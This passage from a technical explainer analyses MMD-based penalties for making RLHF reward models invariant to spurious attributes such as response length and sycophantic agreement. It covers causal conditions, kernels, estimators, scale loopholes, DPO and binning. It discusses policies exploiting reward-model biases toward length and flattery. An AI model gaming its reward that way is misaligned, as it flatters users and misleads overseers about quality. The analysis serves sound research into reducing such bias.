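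Real labels come from pairs, which weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose both responses come independently from the same population, and the labeller picks the one with the higher $q + z$, tossing a coin if they tie. The chance of winning then depends on the kind of response:

| Response | Share of all responses | Chance of being the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 25% | 87.5% |
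| Good and short | 25% | 50% |
| Poor and long | 25% | 50% |
| Poor and short | 25% | 12.5% |

In the chosen group, 80% of short responses and 64% of long ones are good. In the rejected group, the figures are 36% and 20%. Within each group, the ideal reward therefore averages 0.33 points higher for short responses than for long ones. Equalising these averages requires $b \approx 0.16$, while marginal matching still requires $b = 0$.

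If labellers ignored length, the chance of winning would depend only on quality, and quality and length would remain independent within each group. Neither penalty would then count against the ideal reward. So in this setting, label-conditional matching does harm only if the labels are biased, which is when a designer would want a penalty.

### When the attribute follows the choice

In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, by contrast, the preference labels came before the phrase. Each prompt asks a question and includes the user's tentative answer, and each pair already had a chosen and a rejected response. The researchers then added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response otherwise, so the phrase did not influence any labeller's preference.

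Let $q$ be $+1$ for chosen responses and $-1$ for rejected ones, and let $s$ be $+1$ if a response contains the phrase and $-1$ if it doesn't. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are chosen, so the ideal reward $r = q$ averages $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$ among them. Among the responses without it, the average is $-0.6$. The marginal penalty penalizes this gap of 1.2 points even though the phrase has no effect on the reward. The label-conditional penalty is zero because, with or without the phrase, every chosen response scores $+1$ and every rejected response scores $-1$.

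Now let the reward be $r = aq + bs$, where training sets the weights on quality and the phrase. The average reward is $0.6a + b$ with the phrase and $-0.6a - b$ without it. These are equal only if $b = -0.6a$, so a reward that gives quality positive weight must penalize the phrase. With $a = 1$, a correct answer gets 0.4 if it includes the phrase and 1.6 if it doesn't. Matching the averages therefore reverses the bias instead of removing it. Accuracy on the preference data would not reveal the problem, because the chosen response still scores higher in every pair (0.4 against $-0.4$, or 1.6 against $-1.6$).

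MMD is more demanding because it compares whole distributions. With the phrase, 80% of scores equal $a + b$ and 20% equal $-a + b$. Without it, 80% equal $-a - b$ and 20% equal $a - b$. The distributions match only if the two common values are equal, which requires $b = -a$, and the two rare values are equal, which requires $b = a$. Both hold only if $a = b = 0$, which gives every response the same reward. In practice the Bradley-Terry loss counteracts the penalty, so training would end up somewhere between the ideal reward and this useless one, depending on the penalty weight. Label-conditional matching requires only $a + b = a - b$, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is free.

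The preferred version changes here because the order of events is different. The label determined where the phrase went, and the content of an answer is related to the phrase only through that label, so the two are independent once the label is held fixed. This remains true if quality varies within the chosen group, as long as the phrase depends only on the label. Wang and colleagues' measurements on this dataset also favour the label-conditional version.

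That result is poor evidence about which version to use against sycophancy in ordinary preference data. If labellers prefer the response that agrees with them, agreement affects the label, as in the graph with the direct arrow, so the argument for marginal matching applies. A designer who carried the label-conditional version over from the experiment would be relying on how the researchers built the dataset.

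### When length and quality share a cause

Both examples assume that nothing else connects the attribute with quality, which is doubtful for length. Suppose half of all responses come from careful writers and half from careless ones. Of the careful writers' responses, 80% are good and 80% are long, while for careless writers each figure is 20%. Quality and length are independent within each group. Overall, however, 68% of long responses are good, compared with 32% of short ones, because long responses are more likely to come from careful writers.

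The ideal reward $r = q$ now averages $+0.36$ for long responses and $-0.36$ for short ones. Marginal matching penalises this difference. A reward of the form $q + bz$ has equal averages only when $b = -0.36$. Short answers would then score higher than equally good long ones, even though nobody had a bias for length.

Label-conditional matching does not solve the problem. Suppose labellers compare two independent responses purely on quality and break ties with a coin toss. A good response then wins 75% of the time and a poor one 25%. Among chosen responses, 86% of the long ones are good, against 59% of the short ones. The gap in average ideal reward between long and short responses falls only from 0.72 to 0.56. It would vanish only if the label completely determined quality, as in the sycophancy example, which is impossible when the label also depends on the other response in the pair.

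This also makes the size of the marginal penalty a bad measure of an ordinary reward model's bias. A large value may reflect a preference for length, for careful writing, or for both.

If the shared cause is recorded, a designer can match scores within each of its values, for example by comparing long and short responses separately for summaries and for stories. Anthis and Veitch show that, for binary classifiers, matching groups while holding legitimate factors constant is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if no open path remains between the attribute and the part of the input it does not influence. When the cause takes many values, as a difficulty rating does, each value has too few examples to match. Continuous labels raise the same problem, and the penalties designed for them take more computation. An earlier kernel measure, which another team had used to learn counterfactually invariant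 representations, needs three times as many regressions as Pogodin and colleagues' method, and two-thirds of them must be rerun on every minibatch.

The shared cause may also be a property of the labeller. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers regardless of topic. This happens because the people who judge the responses in much preference data also wrote the prompts. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would remove the dependence between the labeller's traits and the prompt.

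Matching within each value of a shared cause also requires overlap, so each value must occur with both long and short responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related case with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to elicit harmful behaviour. They simulated labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often a labeller's objective matched the type of prompt. One of their reward models had an adversarial penalty that discouraged its internal representation from encoding the type of prompt. This model did best when some of the training pairs were mismatched. When none were, it and the models without the penalty all had just below 55% accuracy on mismatched test pairs.

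### "Chosen" is not a task label

Some preference datasets have a second label that is easy to confuse with the preference label. For their experiments on concept bias, Wang and colleagues turned reviews into preference pairs. Each prompt asks for a review's sentiment, the chosen response is the correct word ("positive" or "negative"), and the rejected response is the wrong one. They filtered the reviews so that, for instance, every positive one mentioned food, which made food a spurious sign of positive sentiment.

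The theory for classifiers would imply matching within each sentiment here, since reviewers write to express an opinion they already hold. Matching within "chosen" instead mixes the two sentiments, because the chosen group contains "positive" as the answer to favourable reviews and "negative" as the answer to unfavourable ones.

Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention food are positive, and those that don't are all negative. Take a reward model that gives $+1$ to a correct answer and $-1$ to a wrong one, but on food reviews also adds $b$ to the answer "positive" and subtracts $b$ from "negative". Three comparisons between food reviews and the rest give three different gaps in the average score:

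- Over all responses together, the gap is zero, because every food review contributes one answer of each kind and the two errors cancel.
- Among chosen responses, the average is $1 + 0.8b - 0.2b = 1 + 0.6b$ for food reviews and 1 for the rest, a gap of $0.6b$.
- Among chosen responses to negative reviews, the average is $1 - b$ with food and 1 without it, so the gap is the full $b$.

If only half the food reviews were positive, the gap among chosen responses would also be zero, although the reward model would be just as biased. Comparing negative reviews with and without food would still give $b$. MMD can detect some of what the averages miss, because the errors also spread the scores out. But to make the comparison recommended in the classifier theory, a designer has to record the sentiment and group by it as well as by "chosen" and "rejected". In this dataset, even that works only for negative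 reviews, because there are no positive reviews without food.

### Choosing a version

Anthis and Veitch give a test for any causal graph, based on the routes between $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence. Marginal matching is right if no route is open. Label-conditional matching is right if every open route runs through the label and no route is closed only because the label is a common effect. For preference pairs, the result depends on a few questions about how the data arose.

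1. Did labellers see the attribute before they chose, and could it have swayed them? If so, and nobody later filtered the pairs by their outcome, use marginal matching. Most human preference data on length or agreement should fall here.
2. Did someone add the attribute, or discard pairs, according to which response had won? If so, and the attribute did not sway the labellers, use label-conditional matching.
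3. Did both happen? An example would be a dataset from labellers who favour length, from which the developer has removed most pairs with a short winner. An invariant reward then generally satisfies neither condition. If the discarded pairs still exist, restore them and use marginal matching.
4. Does anything influence both the attribute and the quality of a response, such as the type of task or the care of the writer? If it is on record, match within its values. If not, either version will probably cost some accuracy, which is a reason to keep the penalty weight low.
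5. Does the task have its own label, such as sentiment, that is correlated with the attribute? If so, group by that label too.

Where the answers are uncertain, it can help to compute both penalties on a sample of trustworthy quality ratings, treating the ratings as reward scores. If careful raters give long and short responses the same distribution of ratings overall, marginal matching will not penalise a reward model that agrees with them. If the distributions match only within the chosen and rejected groups, the label-conditional version is safer. The check is reliable only if the raters are careful and do not favour length themselves.

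Neither marginal nor label-conditional independence guarantees invariance, so even a reward model trained with the right penalty needs to be tested on individual responses. This test is cheap for attributes that a language model can rewrite reasonably well. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

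## Computing the penalty: objective, kernel and estimator

Every version requires estimating the MMD between groups of scores at each training step, such as the scores of the short and the long responses in a minibatch. MMD compares individual scores using a function called a kernel, and the estimate depends heavily on how spread out the scores are relative to the kernel's scale. Training can therefore lower the penalty by changing the spread of the scores, without making the reward model less biased.

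### Kernels and the squared MMD

A kernel $k(a,b)$ measures how similar two scores are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two scores must be to count as different. The kernel equals 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores $\sigma$ apart and 0.14 for scores $2\sigma$ apart.

Let $P$ be the distribution of scores for short responses and $Q$ the one for long responses. With $a, a'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $b, b'$ from $Q$, the squared MMD is

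$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between groups. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, all three averages are equal, so the result is zero.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses this quantity to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It defines MMD as the largest difference in average value, $\mathbb{E}f(a) - \mathbb{E}f(b)$, that any function $f$ of limited size and roughness can produce, where the kernel determines what counts as rough. The function that achieves this maximum is proportional to $\mathbb{E}\,k(a,t) - \mathbb{E}\,k(b,t)$. Plotting it against the score $t$ shows where each group has more responses than the other, which helps diagnose a reward model.

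### Which differences a kernel detects

With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = ab$, the formula reduces to $(\mathbb{E}a - \mathbb{E}b)^2$, so the penalty is zero whenever the two means are equal. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

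The Gaussian kernel detects every difference. One way to see this is to write it as an average of cosine waves, $k(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\cos(\omega(a-b))]$, where the frequency $\omega$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. Substituting this into the squared MMD gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\,\big|\varphi_P(\omega) - \varphi_Q(\omega)\big|^2, \qquad \varphi_P(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\,e^{i\omega a}$$

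The function $\varphi_P$ is the characteristic function of $P$, and it determines $P$. Since every frequency has positive weight, the average can be zero only if the two characteristic functions agree everywhere, so $P = Q$. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

The guarantee says nothing about how large the penalty is for a given difference. For normally distributed scores the expectations have exact formulas, which give these values:

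| Difference between the groups | Linear kernel | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0 and 1, both standard deviations 1 | 1 | 0.177 | 0.0097 |
| Both means 0, standard deviations 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.0006 |

The difference in spread counts about half as much as the difference in means at $\sigma = 1$, and about a sixteenth as much at $\sigma = 10$. When the bandwidth is wide compared with the scores, the squared MMD is approximately the squared difference in means divided by $\sigma^2$, so a very wide Gaussian kernel is in practice a linear one.

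Whether the penalty should count differences in spread depends partly on what the designer wants. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that full independence also constrains the spread and tails of the predictions, which can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. They have in mind uses such as credit scoring, where comparable averages may be enough. The tails matter more for a reward model, because training pushes the policy toward responses with unusually high scores. A linear kernel would give the reward model in the second row of the table a penalty of zero. But if the long responses are the group with standard deviation 2, about 16% of them score above 2, compared with 2% of the short ones. If the groups are equally large, 87% of the responses above that level are long.

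### Estimating the MMD from a minibatch

In training, the expectations become averages over the scores at hand. For $m$ scores $a_i$ from one group and $n$ scores $b_j$ from the other, Gretton and colleagues give two estimates. The biased one averages over all pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,b_j)$$

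The unbiased one leaves the self-pairs out:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i,b_j)$$

For example, suppose two short responses score 0 and 1, two long ones score 1 and 2, and $\sigma = 1$. Counting self-pairs, the average similarity is 0.803 within each group and 0.587 between them, so the biased estimate is $2 \times 0.803 - 2 \times 0.587 \approx 0.43$. Without self-pairs, the average similarity within each group drops to 0.607, and the unbiased estimate is 0.04.

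Most of the 0.43 comes from the small sample. If both groups have the same distribution, the biased estimate averages

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)\big(1 - \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')\big)$$

instead of zero. For standard normal scores and $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.42 with two scores per group and 0.05 with sixteen. This excess also affects training, because it gets smaller as the scores move closer together. With the biased estimate and small groups, the penalty therefore pulls all scores towards one another even when the groups already match.

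The unbiased estimate has no such pull on average, but it can be negative. For example, it is −0.39 for two groups that each contain the scores 0 and 1. A negative value does no harm in a training objective, where only the gradient matters. Clipping the estimate at zero makes it biased again, and taking its square root to get MMD causes errors when it is negative. Veitch and colleagues write that they use the estimator from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, but they don't say whether they use the biased or the unbiased version.

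Both estimates take time proportional to $(m+n)^2$. For single scores this is trivial compared with running the language model that produced them.

### The training objective

With the responses sorted into $M$ groups by their value of $Z$, and $P_m(r)$ the distribution of scores in group $m$, the full objective for marginal matching is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m<m'} \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

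Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, not the bandwidth. The label-conditional version computes the sum once for the chosen responses and once for the rejected ones, and adds the two. Wang and colleagues sum over all ordered pairs of groups, which counts each comparison twice and doubles the effect of a given $\lambda$.

The Bradley-Terry loss and the penalty use the same scores. The loss takes the score differences within pairs, while the penalty groups the scores by $Z$ and compares the groups.

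The gradient of the penalty pulls each score towards nearby scores in the other groups and pushes it away from scores in its own. Scores many bandwidths apart hardly affect each other, so if $\sigma$ is too small and the groups are far apart, the penalty is large but its gradient barely helps training reduce it.

### A fixed bandwidth and a free scale

Dividing all four scores in the example by ten makes them 0 and 0.1 in one group and 0.1 and 0.2 in the other. This preserves every ranking and the advantage of long responses relative to other differences in score. But with $\sigma$ still at 1, the biased estimate falls from 0.43 to 0.01.

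Reward scores have no fixed scale, so shrinking them can lower the penalty. This worsens the Bradley-Terry loss, because smaller gaps mean less confident predictions, but the increase can be small. Suppose the scores in each pair differ by one point and the higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Halving all scores raises the loss from 0.582 to 0.609. With the groups from the example, it also lowers the penalty from 0.43 to 0.20, so the total objective falls for any $\lambda$ above about 0.11. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100 in their length experiments.

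Shrunken scores can also make the penalty look successful after reinforcement learning. If the reward is a tenth of its former size, the policy's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r/10\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{10}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - 10\,\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

which is equivalent to keeping the old reward and multiplying the KL weight by ten. The policy then stays closer to its starting point and picks up less of everything the reward model favours, including length and flattery. Some implementations rescale rewards during PPO, which removes this effect. Comparing policies over a range of KL weights also guards against it. Wang and colleagues did so for length, with values from 0.003 to 0.1, but in the sycophancy and concept experiments they list only one initial value, 0.01.

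Expanding the scores can lower the penalty too. For two groups of normally distributed scores whose means are one standard deviation apart, the squared MMD with $\sigma = 1$ is 0.01 when the standard deviation is 0.1, 0.18 when it is 1, and 0.03 when it is 10. It is low at 10 because even two scores from the same group are usually too far apart to count as similar. When the reward model can separate nearly all chosen from rejected responses, the Bradley-Terry loss also falls as the scores expand, so nothing counteracts the expansion.

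A designer can keep the penalty from changing when all scores are multiplied by a constant by scaling the bandwidth with the scores. One way is to divide the scores by their standard deviation before computing the penalty. Another is the median heuristic, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of scores. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) describes the median heuristic as a reasonable default for two-sample tests. For normally distributed scores, it gives a bandwidth of about 0.95 standard deviations.

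If the gradient computation treats the standard deviation or the median as constant, the penalty may still push the scores to shrink at every step, even though shrinking them no longer lowers the penalty. For normally distributed scores and a small difference in means, this push vanishes when $\sigma$ equals one standard deviation, is weak when $\sigma$ equals the median, and persists when $\sigma$ is much larger. Computing the gradient through the normalisation removes it. With either approach, the model can still dilute the difference between groups by adding variation that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, such as prompt offsets.

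Wang and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels as an example but report neither the kernel they used nor its bandwidth, so their penalty weights are hard to reuse. In the table above, moving from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 10$ cuts the penalty for the same difference in means by a factor of 18, so a weight of 1 in one implementation could correspond to 18 in another. Anyone repeating the experiments has to retune $\lambda$ and should record the standard deviation of the scores at each weight. If the standard deviation falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, part of the apparent improvement is only a change in the scale of the scores.

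### Score, representation or log probability

Another choice is whether to apply the penalty to the reward model's hidden representation or to the reward itself. The model first turns the prompt and response into the representation, a list of several thousand numbers in a model of the size Wang and colleagues used, and a final layer turns that list into the reward. They define $f(T)$ as the representation and apply the penalty to it in their text, but in their final objective they apply it to the reward $r(x,y)$. These are different methods, and it is unclear from the paper which one produced the results.

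Matching the representation is stricter than matching the score, because any score computed from a representation independent of $Z$ is also independent of $Z$, but the representation can still encode $Z$ when the score is independent of it. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, favour matching the representation for fair classification because, they argue, a penalty on predictions does not directly shape the representation the classifier uses. They split the representation into a part used for prediction, which they train to be independent of the sensitive attribute, and a part that collects the information about that attribute.

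The case for penalizing the representation is weaker for a reward model. The policy receives only the score, and counterfactual invariance implies an independence condition on the score. Removing every trace of length from the representation may also remove information the model needs to judge whether an answer is complete. A distribution over thousands of dimensions is also far harder to estimate from a minibatch than a distribution over one.

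The problem of scale can also be worse. If training divides the representation by ten and multiplies the final layer's weights by ten, every score stays exactly the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry loss. With a fixed wide bandwidth, the penalty nevertheless falls about a hundredfold. A theorem by Shkabrii and colleagues makes the dependence on those weights explicit. For $K$ classes, and a prediction layer that is linear in $d$ active dimensions with no weight larger than $B$, the largest difference in average output between two groups is at most

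$$c\,B\sqrt{K d}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

where $c$ depends on the number and sizes of the groups and HSIC is a kernel measure of how strongly the representation depends on the attribute. Shrinking the representation lowers the last factor but raises $B$ by as much, so the bound does not improve. Many language models normalise the representation just before the final layer, and applying the penalty after that step largely closes the loophole.

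Veitch and colleagues matched neither of these. Their classifiers output a probability for each label, and they computed the MMD on the logarithms of those probabilities, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10 and batches of 1,024 examples. They warn against using logits, the raw outputs from which a classifier computes its probabilities, because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The prompt offset creates the same problem for reward scores, but it is harder to fix there because the Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to a pair of responses, while the penalty has to assign each response to a group individually.

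If their bandwidth is the $\sigma$ of the formula above, it was wide for this purpose, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same label differ by only 2.2 in log probability. The penalty would then have acted mostly on group averages, except where the classifier was extremely confident. It would also have been small, though their largest penalty weights would partly have made up for this. Their good results with swapped suffixes may therefore depend less on the Gaussian kernel's ability to detect every difference than the theory suggests.

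### The version for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its place it uses an implicit reward, computed from how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Write this ratio as

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is $\beta \log \rho(x,y)$. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend their method to DPO with the objective

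$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(x,y^+) - \beta\log\rho(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(\rho),\,P_{m'}(\rho)\big)$$

The loss uses the logarithm of the ratio, but the penalty uses the ratio itself. The missing logarithm may be a slip, since the paper describes the extension as replacing the reward with DPO's implicit reward. In principle, leaving it out doesn't change when the penalty is zero, because the logarithm is one-to-one, so the ratio is independent of $Z$ if and only if its logarithm is.

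Whether the penalty is computed on the implicit rewards or on the ratios matters a great deal in practice, because the ratio for a whole response is a product over all its tokens and quickly becomes tiny or enormous. Suppose every short response has a log ratio of −5 and every long one −10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1, and a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives a squared MMD of 0.235. The ratios are 0.0067 and 0.00005, and their squared MMD is only 0.00004, so the penalty would do almost nothing to reduce the difference. With log ratios of +5 and +10, the ratios are 148 and about 22,000. The penalty is then at its maximum of 2, with practically no gradient to reduce it.

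Restoring the logarithm would not make this penalty neutral towards length. A log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to vary more for longer responses. If the tokens' contributions were independent and averaged zero, a 400-token response would have twice the standard deviation of a 100-token one, and a Gaussian kernel would penalise that difference even in a policy with no preference for length. Wang and colleagues' experiments all use PPO, so they do not show how either form performs.

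### Kernel penalties without groups

MMD compares groups, so a continuous attribute such as length must first be cut into bins. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids this by using a second kernel $l$ on the attribute. It measures whether responses with similar attribute values also tend to have similar scores. For $n$ responses the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad K_{ij} = k(r_i,r_j),\quad L_{ij} = l(z_i,z_j)$$

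where $H$ is the matrix that subtracts averages. With Gaussian kernels on both sides, the true HSIC is zero only if score and attribute are independent. MMD is a special case. For two equally common groups and an attribute kernel that is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared MMD. With a continuous attribute the designer has to choose a bandwidth for the second kernel, which plays much the same part as the width of a bin.

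The choice of kernel matters here too. Petrulionyte and colleagues simulated data in which the average prediction varied with the attribute along a curve, and found that an HSIC penalty limited to linear association failed to detect it. A linear kernel on length would similarly miss a reward model that scores medium-length answers higher than both short and long ones. Petrulionyte and colleagues' own method regresses the score on the attribute and penalises the variance of the fitted values, so it targets only changes in the average score. On crime data from US communities with ten continuous demographic attributes, HSIC did about as well as their method over most of the range.

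Two further penalties apply when scores should be independent of $Z$ only after conditioning on another variable. The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) is the earlier measure whose repeated regressions make it costly. Pogodin and colleagues call their cheaper alternative the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE). It works in two stages:

1. Before training, a regression on held-out data predicts kernel features of the attribute from the conditioning variable $Y$. Subtracting the predictions leaves the part of the attribute that $Y$ does not explain.
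2. During training, the penalty measures how strongly the model's representation is associated with that remainder, weighting pairs of examples by how similar their values of $Y$ are.

The first stage does not involve the model being trained, so it only has to be run once. With sufficiently rich kernels, CIRCE is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds. Matching within a continuous shared cause, such as prompt difficulty, would require this method, but matching within "chosen" and "rejected" does not. Pogodin and colleagues tested CIRCE on synthetic data and images, where a few numbers describe the attribute and the label. Its performance on reward models is an open question.

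## Dividing the spurious attribute into bins

Length takes so many values that grouping responses by exact word count would leave most of them alone in their group. Wang and colleagues instead divide the range of the attribute into $M$ bins and sum the MMD between every pair of bins. The shortage of responses at each length is a stronger reason for binning than the one they give, which is to save computation, because kernels on single scores take little compute. However, a wide bin hides any bias among the responses inside it.

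### Where to put the boundaries

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of lengths, and equal-count bins each hold the same number of responses. The choice matters because lengths are usually skewed, with many short responses and a long tail. As an illustration, suppose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 words, and compare ten bins of each kind:

| | Equal width | Equal count |
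|---|---|---|
| Shortest bin | 0–100 words, 39% of responses | 0–21 words, 10% of responses |
| Longest bin | over 900 words, 1% of responses | over 461 words, 10% of responses |
| Responses in the emptiest bin, out of 256 | about 2 | about 26 |
| Share of the variance in length that lies inside bins | 3% | 11% |

Equal-width bins leave too few examples in the tail bins. Equal-count bins separate lengths that differ trivially, such as 15 and 30 words, but group everything from 461 words upward into one bin, which accounts for nearly all of the 11%.

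A reward model can favour length inside the top bin with almost no increase in the MMD penalty. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every bin, and the model then adds a quarter of a point in the top bin for every 200 words above that bin's average of 661 and subtracts at the same rate below it. The bin's mean stays at 0 and its standard deviation rises to 1.03. If we treat the scores as normal and use a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$, the squared MMD between this bin and any other is about 0.0002. But a policy trained to exploit length would end up in this bin, where lengthening an answer from 461 words to 1,461 gains 1.25 points.

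Bins that double in width (up to 25 words, 25–50, 50–100 and so on, with the last starting at 800) are a reasonable compromise. In the same example, the six bins below 800 words each hold between 10% and 24% of responses, and the last holds 2%. Wang and colleagues do not report how they placed their boundaries.

Measuring bias also involves choosing bins. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average the rewards of chosen mathematics solutions within equal-count length bins and report the standard deviation of those averages. Equal counts make the averages about equally reliable, but the standard deviation would not reflect a trend inside the longest bin either.

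### How many responses a bin receives

In their length experiments, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins with a batch size of 128, split into 16 per GPU. If the batch size counts preference pairs, a batch has 256 responses and each of the eight devices has 32. With equal-count bins, the average number of responses per bin is then:

| Bins | Whole batch | Whole batch, chosen only | One device | One device, chosen only |
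|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the batch size counts single responses, all these numbers halve. The paper does not specify whether the penalty pools scores across devices or each device computes its own, which makes a large difference with 30 bins.

Suppose each device computes its own and two bins contain one response each, with scores $r$ and $r'$. The biased estimate is then

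$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = k(r,r) + k(r',r') - 2k(r,r') = 2 - 2k(r,r')$$

This is zero only if the two scores are equal. For scores one point apart and $\sigma = 1$, it is 0.79, whether the longer response scored higher because of its length or because it was correct. Summed over all pairs of bins, the penalty would mostly measure how spread out the scores are.

In that situation, the marginal and label-conditional versions also differ for a reason unrelated to the causal graph. The marginal version pulls chosen and rejected scores together, which directly opposes the Bradley-Terry loss, while the label-conditional version pulls scores together only within each group, which conflicts little with the loss. Sparse bins alone could therefore explain a better result for the label-conditional version.

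The unbiased estimate avoids this pull, but it needs at least two responses in each bin. If 32 responses fall into 30 equally likely bins at random, about ten bins stay empty, eleven get one response and nine get two or more. On average, the device could then compare fewer than 40 of the 435 pairs of bins. Only about three bins would have two or more of its 16 chosen responses.

Even with a binary attribute, a batch can have too few examples in some bins. The sycophancy experiment used a batch size of 32 across four GPUs. If that means eight pairs per device, there is a 17% chance that all eight chosen responses contain the planted phrase and none of the rejected ones do, in which case the label-conditional penalty has nothing to compare on that device. Veitch and colleagues used only binary attributes and much larger batches of 1,024. In their product-review data, the smallest combination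 of label and attribute averaged about 154 examples per batch.

### The number of bins changes the penalty weight

Ten bins make 45 pairs, twenty make 190 and thirty make 435. If the average squared MMD per pair is 0.05, the sum is 2.25 with ten bins and 21.75 with thirty. The same $\lambda$ therefore penalises the same bias almost ten times as heavily with thirty bins.

Wang and colleagues combined their three bin counts with penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100. Their formula sums the penalty over pairs of bins without averaging. If their code does the same, a weight of 10 with ten bins (10 × 45 pairs = 450) is about as strong as a weight of 1 with thirty bins (1 × 435 pairs = 435). Comparing bin counts at a fixed weight $\lambda$ would then mostly compare penalty strengths.

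Dividing the sum by the number of pairs fixes the scale but still gives every pair the same weight. In the equal-width example, the five longest bins hold 8% of the responses and take part in 35 of the 45 comparisons, so the noisiest estimates dominate. An alternative is to weight each pair by the shares $p_m$ and $p_{m'}$ of responses in its two bins. The sum then simplifies to

$$\sum_{m<m'} p_m\,p_{m'}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m,P_{m'}) = \sum_m p_m\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m,P)$$

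where $P$ is the distribution of all scores together. This compares each bin with the whole, and its size no longer grows with the number of pairs. With a linear kernel it equals the variance of the bin averages, the quantity that Petrulionyte and colleagues penalise. The drawback is that rare groups count for little. That is tolerable for 900-word answers but much less so for a small ethnic group, where the point of the penalty may be to protect the minority.

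### Attributes of the response, the prompt or both

The two responses to a prompt can differ in length and so fall into different bins. When they do, the penalty and the Bradley-Terry loss both act on the difference between their scores.

A concept mentioned in a review, or the race of a patient in a medical question, is usually a property of the prompt. Both responses to the prompt then fall into the same bin, and the penalty only compares scores under different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not change when the same amount is added to both responses' scores, so part of what the penalty measures does not affect which response wins. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 128 pairs contain 256 responses but only 128 independent values of the attribute.

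Assigning a response to an agreement bin requires reading the prompt as well, because "Paris is the capital" agrees with one user and contradicts another. Agreement is also sometimes correct. Suppose users' guesses are right 70% of the time, and every pair has one response that accepts the guess and one that rejects it. A perfect reward model that gives $+1$ to correct answers and $-1$ to incorrect ones would average $+0.4$ for agreement and $-0.4$ for disagreement. Marginal matching would penalise this gap although the reward model is not sycophantic. It would be fairer to compare agreeing and disagreeing responses separately among correct answers and among incorrect ones, but this requires knowing which answers are correct.

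Wang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by binning responses on the stock phrase "Yes, you are right." Their prompt template also gives the correct answer as the user's guess, so the phrase is true whenever it appears. The attribute in that experiment is effectively a property of the response, and success at removing it is little evidence of whether a penalty could handle agreement with a user who is wrong.

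### The sixty demographic bins

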